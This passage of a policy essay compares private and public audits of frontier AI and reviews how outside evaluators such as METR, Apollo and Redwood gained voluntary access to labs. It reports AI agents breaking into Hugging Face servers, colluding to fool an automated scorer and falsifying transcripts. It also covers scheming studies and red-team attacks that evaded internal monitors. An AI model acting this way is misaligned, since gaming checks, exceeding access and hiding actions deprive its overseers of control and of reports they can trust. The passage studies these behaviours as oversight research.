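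Foreign governments might accept a private certificate more readily than one from an American agency. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven private regulators that check facial recognition systems for fairness. Some inspect the training data, some run statistical tests on the results, and one convenes jury-like panels of ordinary people. In their example, Canada licenses all seven, while Japan rejects the jury method and the United Arab Emirates rejects training-data inspections. A company can sell in all three countries by hiring a regulator that uses statistical tests, and each government still sets its own fairness targets.

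This would be an advantage over a treaty, which requires everyone to agree on the same rule. Hadfield and Clark describe an attempt to harmonise medical device regulation, which began in 1992 and failed after twenty years. For frontier AI, though, acceptance abroad is still a forecast. European officials might trust an auditor whose main clients are American labs no more than they trust the US government.

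### Did expertise keep the fire-safety bodies alive?

Supporters of private audit bodies also expect their expertise to outlast any one law or government. Private fire-safety organisations in the United States are the best precedent, because two have lasted since the 1890s.

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) and the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) both grew out of the insurance industry. In 1893 Boston insurers sent a young electrical engineer, William Merrill, to Chicago because they were worried about the electric lighting at the World's Fair. The next year, with insurers' support, he set up a testing laboratory there that became UL. In 1896 people from the insurance and sprinkler trades founded the NFPA. Installers around Boston had been struggling with nine different sprinkler standards. Since 1911 the NFPA has also run the National Electrical Code, a rulebook for safe wiring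 that its committees still revise every three years.

These organisations kept their skills through wars, depressions and many changes of government. They also began work before most of the laws that now rely on them, which fits the institutions-first approach.

However, from early on, even manufacturers that thought UL's tests were a waste of time had good reasons to pass them. Insurers, who paid for the fires, could raise the premium for a building with untested equipment or refuse to cover it. States and cities then wrote the electrical code into law, so an inspector could refuse to approve a badly wired house. Federal workplace rules now require a recognised laboratory to approve many electrical products. Hadfield and Clark note that the US government told its agencies in 1982 to rely on private standards, and that Congress put a similar instruction into law in 1995.

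The history of steam boilers shows that expert safety standards can fail when no one enforces them. Hadfield and Clark mention the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia, a private body that developed boiler safety standards in 1836, after explosions on riverboats had killed many people. But boat owners could ignore the standards until Congress created an effective inspection service in 1852, and steamboats kept exploding in the meantime.

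Insurers and building codes probably explain most of why companies followed the fire standards, though the credit can't be divided exactly. Expertise better explains why governments adopted these standards instead of writing their own. It also helps explain why UL survived, and many manufacturers stayed with it, after the federal workplace regulator began to recognise competing laboratories in the late 1980s.

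AI auditors would start with two disadvantages. Fires happen every day, so insurers quickly learn which precautions work and can set their prices accordingly, but they have no such record for AI catastrophes. People also agree that houses should not burn down and, as Hadfield and Clark say, that boilers should not explode, but they disagree about how much usefulness to give up for safer AI. UL and the NFPA are famous because they lasted, so a fair test would also include the private safety bodies that closed or were ignored.

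### When governments do the auditing themselves

Stein and colleagues compared how nine industries or systems handle audits: aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial products, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. Eight of the cases are American, and the one on online platforms is from the EU.

Stein and colleagues divided each audit into three jobs: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. They then recorded how far a public body took part in each job and compared this with the industry's features. Public bodies did more of the work in audits that the researchers call critical. An audit is more critical if failures could badly hurt outsiders, the risks are uncertain, the company's claims are expensive to check, and the information is sensitive. Public bodies also did more where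 a few companies dominated the market.

In aviation, government staff are heavily involved in all three jobs. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the security evidence, and the government checks only the auditors. This arrangement suits radio devices because there are a great many of them, each can do relatively little harm, and testing them doesn't reveal dangerous secrets.

Stein and colleagues use this pattern to propose three steps for deciding who should run an audit, starting with how critical the audit is. If it is highly critical, they think a public body or an auditor appointed by one should do it. They would let companies pick their own auditors only where people understand the risks well and the tests are standardised.

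The second step is to assess efficiency by considering how many audits the industry needs, how rare the skills are, and who has the staff and access or could get them quickly. A large volume of audits favours private firms, as long as the audits don't require sensitive information. The third step is to give the work to the auditors whose strengths fit these needs.

Frontier AI has few developers, sensitive information and potentially very high stakes. In the biological weapons example, a failure could kill people who never used the model, and experts disagree about how likely that is. Thorough tests are slow and require access to the model's internals, and a record of the prompts that worked would be valuable to terrorists. The first step therefore points clearly to public auditors. Under the second step, government staff could plausibly test every important model because there are few labs,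 but the government would first have to recruit people with very rare skills.

Stein and colleagues would leave some audits of the same company to private firms under public supervision. These include checks on whether managers followed their own release procedure, which require less access to secret information and resemble audits in other industries, and standard tests that need only ordinary access to a model. Private firms would also do most security audits, except those that involve especially sensitive information. An audit of how a lab protects the weights of its most dangerous model would surely fall under that exception.

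Hadfield and Clark's proposal depends on having enough developers to keep several private regulators in competition, while Stein and colleagues see public auditing as more practical when there are few companies to audit. So as long as about five labs lead the field, the case for public testing of the most dangerous capabilities is stronger than the case for a market for that testing.

But this comparison shows only what governments have chosen to do. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether the public audits worked better. Aviation is one of the most public regimes they studied, yet the Boeing crashes happened under it. Their measures are also rough. They judged the uncertainty of a risk partly by the length of the technical standards about it, and the importance of a risk to the public by the number of Google News results. With nine cases, one or two different scores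 could change the pattern.

The public option would also need many more people. Stein and colleagues scaled the number of audit staff at several US public bodies to the size of the US AI industry, estimated at $25 billion in 2024.

| Area | Audit staff at the public body | Scaled to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250 to 2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600 to 900 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100 to 200 |
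| Power grid cybersecurity | Fewer than 30 | 250 to 400 |
| Radio devices | Fewer than 30 | Fewer than 30 |

One estimate is that a large jurisdiction would need hundreds of auditors if AI stays highly critical and concentrated. The estimate is uncertain, as its wide range shows, and it comes with the caveat that an industry's revenue may be a poor guide to how many audits it needs. Five labs with enormous revenues, for example, might need fewer auditors than fifty small ones. Still, an office with a few dozen staff would probably struggle to test every major model in depth while also supervising private auditors.

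### The UK's public testers

The UK already has a public body that does some of this work, the AI Security Institute, which was founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. According to Hadfield and Clark, the government created it in the belief that governments should provide "publicly accountable evaluations of AI systems". The institute hired technical specialists and built a testing tool called Inspect, which Stein and colleagues recommend as a model for how public bodies can help other evaluators.

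The institute weakens the argument that only private bodies can attract the necessary talent. Ball himself counts it among the public bodies that hired well. It also survived the 2024 change of government, when Labour kept what the Conservatives had founded. It is only three years old, much younger than UL, and its new name shows that ministers can change a public body's priorities. But private bodies depend on clients and donors, who can change their minds too.

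The institute's history partly supports building institutions first. The UK assembled a team of experts before it wrote detailed rules for frontier AI, and the team learned by testing real models. This suggests that whether a country builds expertise before writing rules is a separate question from whether its experts work for the government or a private firm. The case for investing early in expertise is strong either way, but the case for requiring private experts is much weaker, at least for tests that involve dangerous secrets.

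The institute's weakness is its lack of legal power. Hadfield and Clark observe that the UK has not required developers to use its tests, so the institute relies on companies for access.

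## What have outside assessors achieved where companies let them in voluntarily?

American evaluators, like the UK's AI Security Institute, depend on AI companies for access. During 2025 and 2026 several companies gave them access, and the evaluators found faults that the companies had missed. The companies say they fixed at least some of these faults. But they also decided what the evaluators could examine, for how long, and how much of the evidence the public could read.

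Most of the record of voluntary access concerns one organisation, METR, which has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Its experience is good evidence of what skilled assessors can do without legal power, but weaker evidence of what a less respected auditor could negotiate.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. An agent is an AI system that works through many steps by itself, such as running commands and reading the results. On 28 July, METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate such incidents. The next day, it agreed with OpenAI to investigate this one.

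*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the inquiry at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt joined them under contract from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but after they raised questions about the data, OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for two days each time. They published their report on 26 August.

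OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had received, what they did, why they did it, whether they tried to hide it and how they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the design of the test had contributed to the behaviour. It also chose the period to investigate, 26 June to 13 July, although it says agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and were still compromising its systems after 13 July.

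The investigators examined the agents much more than the company. They did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in reached, or whether OpenAI's plans would prevent another one.

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1.2 million entries from the main message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. It also supplied about 1,300 transcripts, each recording what one agent did and the reasoning it wrote down. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for each set of data.

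METR had proposed a more thorough investigation than the one at OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thought investigators would need to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and search the training data for related incidents. At OpenAI, the investigators could not run the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed to its own researchers too. The agreement also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators could describe what the agents did, but could not determine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

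The investigators had far more transcripts for their third visit than for the first two. For the first two, they had only about 285, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196, using a simple search for agents that had interacted with the message board. To test whether the records were complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95 percent of the messages.

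They also corrected a basic mistake on the third visit. They had thought a word they kept seeing on the board meant a phase of a project, but it was the name of an agent that had been organising many of the others. If the inquiry had ended after two days, the published report could well have included that mistake.

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used the board, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal answers. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts. The investigators saw only small, obvious experiments in falsification, but future auditors will have to consider whether they can trust a company's logs of what its agents did.

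It is hard to tell how much of this OpenAI already knew. The company had described parts of the incident at the Black Hat security conference in early August, and its own written report drew partly on the investigators' work. The investigators clearly added an outside account, with the evidence for each conclusion and a frank list of the gaps.

The inquiry's biggest weakness was that three people could not read all the evidence. Most transcripts were extremely long, so the investigators handed much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also ran about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI provided free credits for the model, and the investigators estimate they used about $400,000 worth. METR accepts such credits but takes no payment for its assessments.

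The analysis agents made errors that the investigators took some time to catch, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One of them failed to say plainly that an agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the analysis agents had lied to them, but say that nobody could have done a similar inquiry in that time without AI. Using another developer's model might reduce the conflict, but OpenAI would then have had to let a competitor's product read its records.

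OpenAI could redact anything not already public, except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to thirty. The investigators state that the text notes any other removal by OpenAI that was important to their conclusions.

They also admit they knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate the next serious incident, and that this affected some of their decisions during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Still, an assessor who depends on invitations has a reason to be gentle, and readers cannot tell what the assessor chose to leave out.

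### Faults that outsiders found

In 2025, OpenAI voluntarily let CAISI examine ChatGPT Agent, a product that can carry out tasks on a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the federal team found two new security flaws. The team at first thought that attackers could not exploit them, but learned after more work that they could.

In 2025, Apollo Research worked with OpenAI on covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They found this behaviour in models from several companies, then trained versions of two OpenAI models to reason about a rule against scheming before acting. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. Some rare but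 serious failures remained, and the models may have behaved better because they recognised the tests. OpenAI took part voluntarily, as developers did in the government institutes' pre-release tests.

The best evidence that outsiders find problems that companies miss comes from attacks on monitoring systems. Anthropic and OpenAI monitor the AI agents they use internally for signs of misbehaviour, and METR has tried to evade the monitors at both companies. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems and had found several new weaknesses.

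Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to do similar work at OpenAI. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they too found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it relies on in practice, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

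OpenAI needed this system to work and had its own experts, yet two outsiders found holes in it within three weeks. This is stronger evidence for outside expertise than a clean test confirming the company's results would have been, because it is very difficult to learn much from test results about settings the testers did not try, as Alex Mallen of Redwood explains in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, adds that results are less reliable when evaluators test groups of agents instead of a single model.

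METR has continued to assess Anthropic's written arguments about risk since its 2025 review of the company's sabotage report, and by May 2026 it was publicly disagreeing with them. Anthropic had argued in a February report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the unpublished material the reviewers saw, including a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen of their questions.

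METR's review is one of the closest things so far to an adequacy assessment of a frontier developer, and Anthropic deserves credit for sharing internal material with a reviewer that was free to disagree. But METR could not make Anthropic strengthen its argument or restrict the model in the meantime.

### From "employee-like access" to signed agreements

All these assessors came to do a particular job and then left. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged a more permanent arrangement, with independent evaluators embedded in each company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made his pledge on 12 September, when he also called for slower AI development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the evaluators at his company "employee-like access".

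Anthropic announced the terms of access for METR, an outside evaluator, on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

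Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks. The team cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work with its competitors could leak the architecture, though it says it will try to share it where the risk justifies doing so. To limit leaks, the team keeps its work secret even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

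Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that banks cannot choose to remove their examiners.

Only METR has these terms. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. So the outside reviewer for one of the most dangerous kinds of misuse has the weakest right to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after this review.

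OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said assessors would get some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. OpenAI said the programme also supports its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement it signed in September.

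The table gives the main terms. METR's assessment is about reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the developer rewards a model for doing well on tasks. Goodfire studies what happens inside models as they work.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; possibly a broader test of monitoring | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring training runs and correcting unwanted behaviour |
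| **Staff** | Six | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| **Duration** | Four months | Unclear | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Unclear |
| **Access to employees** | Those OpenAI approves; Apollo can ask for others | Unclear | Those OpenAI approves | Works with OpenAI's researchers |
| **Access to internal Slack messages** | No | No | No | No |
| **Who may redact** | OpenAI, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI, for confidential information | OpenAI, for confidential information | OpenAI, for confidential information |
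| **Who may publish** | Apollo, in two reports | METR | Transluce, except results about models used only inside OpenAI | Goodfire, though its work is mainly for OpenAI's staff |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praises the choice of assessors but argues that their access is nothing like an employee's. He also points out that none of the four will audit OpenAI's compliance with its own safety practices and commitments. Their work is closer to research on a few difficult technical questions, and in Goodfire's case it resembles contract work for OpenAI.

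In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the groups seemed able to talk with employees, though such conversations help assessors discover what they have overlooked. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a problem without her managers knowing would therefore have good reason not to contact Apollo. Von Arx also considers the lack of access to Slack, the company's messaging system, a serious omission, because assessors cannot see what employees tell each other.

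In October, METR said that outsiders experimenting on unreleased models would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine also objects that OpenAI can often approve the individual members of an assessor's team. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it is not a neutral critic, but these objections rest on terms that OpenAI and the assessors published.

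OpenAI replied that nobody has yet established standards for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. A spokesperson said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, said the company was giving "deep access" to the tools and models that matter most for checking important safety claims.

OpenAI has a point that an assessor studying one training run does not need to read every message in the company. METR will also set its own priorities within the run, which gives it more freedom than a fixed list of questions would. But Altman promised more than the access OpenAI considered necessary for a particular project. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes much closer to what both men promised in September.

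### Who decides what the public can read

Companies and assessors argued most about publication. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. An assessor often can't explain a risk without the information that the company most wants to protect. METR responded by proposing that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that assessors disclose redactions and limits on their access. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more flexible.

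The terms of an assessment can affect how much the public learns from it. After testing OpenAI's monitors, METR and Redwood gave the company a private 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the assessors could not independently disclose what kinds of redactions it had made. Readers learned that OpenAI had fixed some weaknesses, but could not judge how serious those weaknesses had been or whether the fixes were likely to work.

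METR's report on Anthropic in November was far more informative, but readers still could not check much of it. METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI, though it considered that figure very uncertain.

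Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 times. METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR described three such models, whose training finished between July and October. An outsider who could test only public products would have missed this evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence because the employees had put little effort into their answers, and because individual speedups do not necessarily make the whole company faster by the same amount.

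Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions, and METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR's team had some disagreements about the findings, which makes the missing evidence more important.

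Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive. He also said that publishing exactly what caused the speed-up could help other developers speed up, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He added that METR had been completely free to reach its own conclusions, and that the project was separate from the embedded programme.

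This is a reasonable argument for keeping some details secret, but a weaker one for letting Anthropic decide which ones, since the company benefits from secrecy whether or not publication would be dangerous. A column in Financial Express suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide instead, and that the public version still include the assessor's conclusion and the reasons for each redaction.

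METR tried a simpler method in March 2026, when it read the unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the company's redactions against four criteria (METR, 2026). Readers still had to trust METR, but they no longer had to take Anthropic's word that the redactions were fair. The method depends on letting the assessor see the whole document and comment freely on what is missing, as METR's embedded team can now do at Anthropic.

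Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has a similar protection. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them. But it cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The restriction on employee information would stop Apollo from publishing a rumour as fact, but it could also prevent it from publishing a true warning from an employee who has no documents to prove it.

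### What the company can take back

In October OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI said the three had violated its policies on sensitive information. Korbak and Mikita Balesni, another of the three, believe they were fired over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to embedding assessors.

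The public cannot tell who is right, but the dismissals may hurt the assessments either way. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak up, and an assessor with permission to interview employees will learn little from those who think an honest answer could get them fired.

No company in these cases removed an assessor. Companies would rarely need to, because most of the agreements are short or cover a single project. OpenAI can wait until Transluce's six weeks or Apollo's four months end, then offer worse terms or no new agreement. METR's broader test of OpenAI's monitoring will go ahead only if both sides agree on its scope. Anthropic has given METR more freedom, but that commitment is voluntary, and no law would stop Anthropic from withdrawing it.

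The embedded programmes are also too new to judge by their results. According to The Geek, OpenAI's assessors signed their agreements in mid-November, and Apollo had not said when its four months would begin. METR also had a separate inquiry to complete at Anthropic. In September, the company had announced that METR would spend eight weeks investigating four incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to The Blaze's otherwise hostile *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026). METR's list of publications up to 5 November includes no report on those incidents.

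The companies have mostly made changes that required little sacrifice, such as fixing security holes. None of these assessments is known to have delayed a model. METR's November findings could be a harder test for Anthropic. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report alongside Anthropic's safety framework and concluded that the company had apparently crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Cotra did not present herself as one of the investigators. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stands against the framework, along with new safety and security measures. METR cannot require Anthropic to accept Cotra's reading, so Anthropic will decide for itself whether it has crossed the threshold.

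## Why require audits by law?

Anthropic's safety framework is voluntary, so the company can judge for itself whether it has crossed a threshold. Supporters of the mandate-first approach want a law that lets someone else make such judgements and act on them. They think voluntary audits will fail for four connected reasons.

Careless developers have the most to lose from an audit, because a company that skipped its biology tests to release a model sooner can expect a bad report. If audits are voluntary, auditors will spend their time at companies that test their models thoroughly and can expect a good one. Few developers had promised outside compliance reviews by May 2025, which fits this pattern. But a company can also turn down an audit to save money or protect secrets, so a refusal is weak evidence of carelessness.

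Competition makes it more tempting to refuse an audit. Suppose two developers plan to release similar models in March. One accepts a two-month audit, loses customers to the other and has a good reason to skip the next audit. If a law delays both releases by two months, neither developer gains an advantage. According to Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, the conflict between profit and safety will probably grow, because more capable models are both more profitable to release and more dangerous. Apollo expects most developers to avoid slow, expensive audits unless regulation requires them.

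An auditor without legal backing can't force a company to hand over documents it wants to keep private, or to fix the problems she finds. METR could criticise Anthropic's argument about automated research, for example, but could not make the company act. Apollo Research thinks that audits have little point if they lead to no action, and that regulators should eventually be able to stop a deployment on an auditor's advice. Apollo would get more work from a mandate, and it admits that auditors may have an incentive to lobby for more regulation rather than good regulation.

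Auditors also need some assurance of clients. A firm that wants to check biological risks has to hire biologists, build secure computer systems and set money aside for lawsuits before it earns any fees. It may decide not to enter the market if its five possible clients can all cancel. This is the weakest of the four reasons, because METR became one of the most skilled evaluators without a mandate and without charging for its assessments. A mandate would probably produce more auditors, but developers would buy whatever audits satisfied the law, and those might take less skill than METR's work.

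### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The best evidence that competition weakens voluntary commitments comes from Anthropic, the first company to publish a safety framework. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026 it published version 3.0, which drops the promise. Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, a summary of a report in TIME.

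Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, compare the two policies for GovAI, a research organisation. The main differences are as follows.

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic can't provide adequate safeguards** | It would pause, with an exception if rivals went ahead without similar safeguards | It makes no promise to pause |
| **Protecting model weights from state-backed thieves** | Anthropic's own commitment at higher capability levels | A recommendation for the whole industry |
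| **Existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse** | In place | Anthropic promises to keep them, whatever rivals do |
| **Assessment of overall risk** | No regular report | A public report every three to six months |
| **Future safety goals** | Tied to capability levels | A public list of goals that do not bind the company |

Anthropic's main reason for requiring audits by law is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that this had not happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

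Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but often it could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models come out before such trials finish. The federal government had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some of the strongest safeguards may be impossible for one company to build. The research institute RAND describes security against the top-priority attacks of the most capable states as "currently not possible".

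Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, thinks the old pledge was distorting the company's judgement. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced a pause or slowdown with little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls.

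In Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, Shakeel Hashim accepts much of Anthropic's logic but argues that the company should have written that it "will not" commit alone, rather than that it "cannot". He reads its new Responsible Scaling Policy as an admission that voluntary commitments don't work. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic is giving up hard barriers to release and relying on arguments that it finds reasonable itself. One commenter on Karnofsky's post wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving that impression.

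Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, then came to prefer an honest statement to a promise Anthropic probably wouldn't have kept. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

Besides competition, Anthropic faced pressure from the Pentagon, which was threatening the company's $200 million defence contract during the week of the rewrite. A source quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* said the timing was unrelated, which is more believable because Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year. *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amodei had spoken a week before the rewrite about how hard it was to balance safety with commercial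 pressure.

The rewrite is one decision by one company. Anthropic dropped the pledge before it had to pause, so nobody can know whether it would have paused. But its reasoning applies to its rivals too. Amodei and the head of Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

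Anthropic had also adjusted its rules before. According to its change log (Anthropic, 2026), the company once finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. In October 2024 it extended the deadline to six months, explaining that this would prevent rushed tests. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter safeguards, it narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* dated 8 July 2026 was the fifth that year. Anthropic disclosed these changes, and some of them may have been sensible, but it was rewriting rules that it had to follow itself.

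Some changes strengthened outside checks. In April 2026, Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. In October it gave METR's embedded team far more access than any law required. Over the year, Anthropic became more willing to allow outside review but less willing to promise that it would stop. Its record is therefore a stronger argument for legal consequences than for legally required access.

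Voluntary commitments had some effect while they were easy to keep. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have built such strong defences against biological and chemical misuse without its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version.

Karnofsky thinks some developers close to the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, and rejects the common description of the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, every company would prefer a general slowdown to a general race, but each speeds up because it can't trust the others. A voluntary agreement, verified by good auditors, might solve that problem. If Karnofsky is right, though, such an agreement would leave out the companies that most need to join. Only a law could bind those companies, and they would also lobby hardest against it.

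### What private bodies can't do alone

Hadfield and Freedman argue in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that private oversight needs the state even when the private experts are excellent. Andrew Freedman co-founded and runs Fathom, so he has a stake in the licensed audit bodies they recommend.

AI oversight has both a technical gap and a democratic one. Governments know less about AI than the companies that build it, and they struggle to turn a public demand for safety into specific requirements. Private experts can help with that. But developers also decide which risks everyone else will live with. The public has no vote on those decisions, and private auditors can't give it one, however much they know about the models.

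American railways agreed among themselves on time zones and track gauges, and private bodies coordinate the technical rules of the internet. Finance also needed government oversight, so after the 1929 crash Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission, which now supervises FINRA, a private body that regulates thousands of brokerage firms. One difference between railways and AI is that a railway gains by keeping the same time as its neighbours, whereas an AI developer can gain by ignoring a safety standard, at least until something goes wrong.

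Hadfield and Freedman leave four jobs to government: deciding which risks are acceptable, setting a minimum standard for everyone, saying who is liable for harm, and licensing private overseers or removing their licences. The claim that insurers would push developers into audits without a mandate depends especially on the government's liability rules, because insurers can't price the risk until they know who will have to pay.

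They also warn that self-regulation can weaken support for binding law by making companies look accountable when they aren't. The evidence on this is mixed. Anthropic says that voluntary frameworks like its own informed the laws in California and New York and the EU's Code of Practice. But those rules mainly made leading companies' existing practices mandatory. New York's legislators went further and passed an audit requirement, then dropped it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Lobbying explains their decision to drop it better than self-regulation does.

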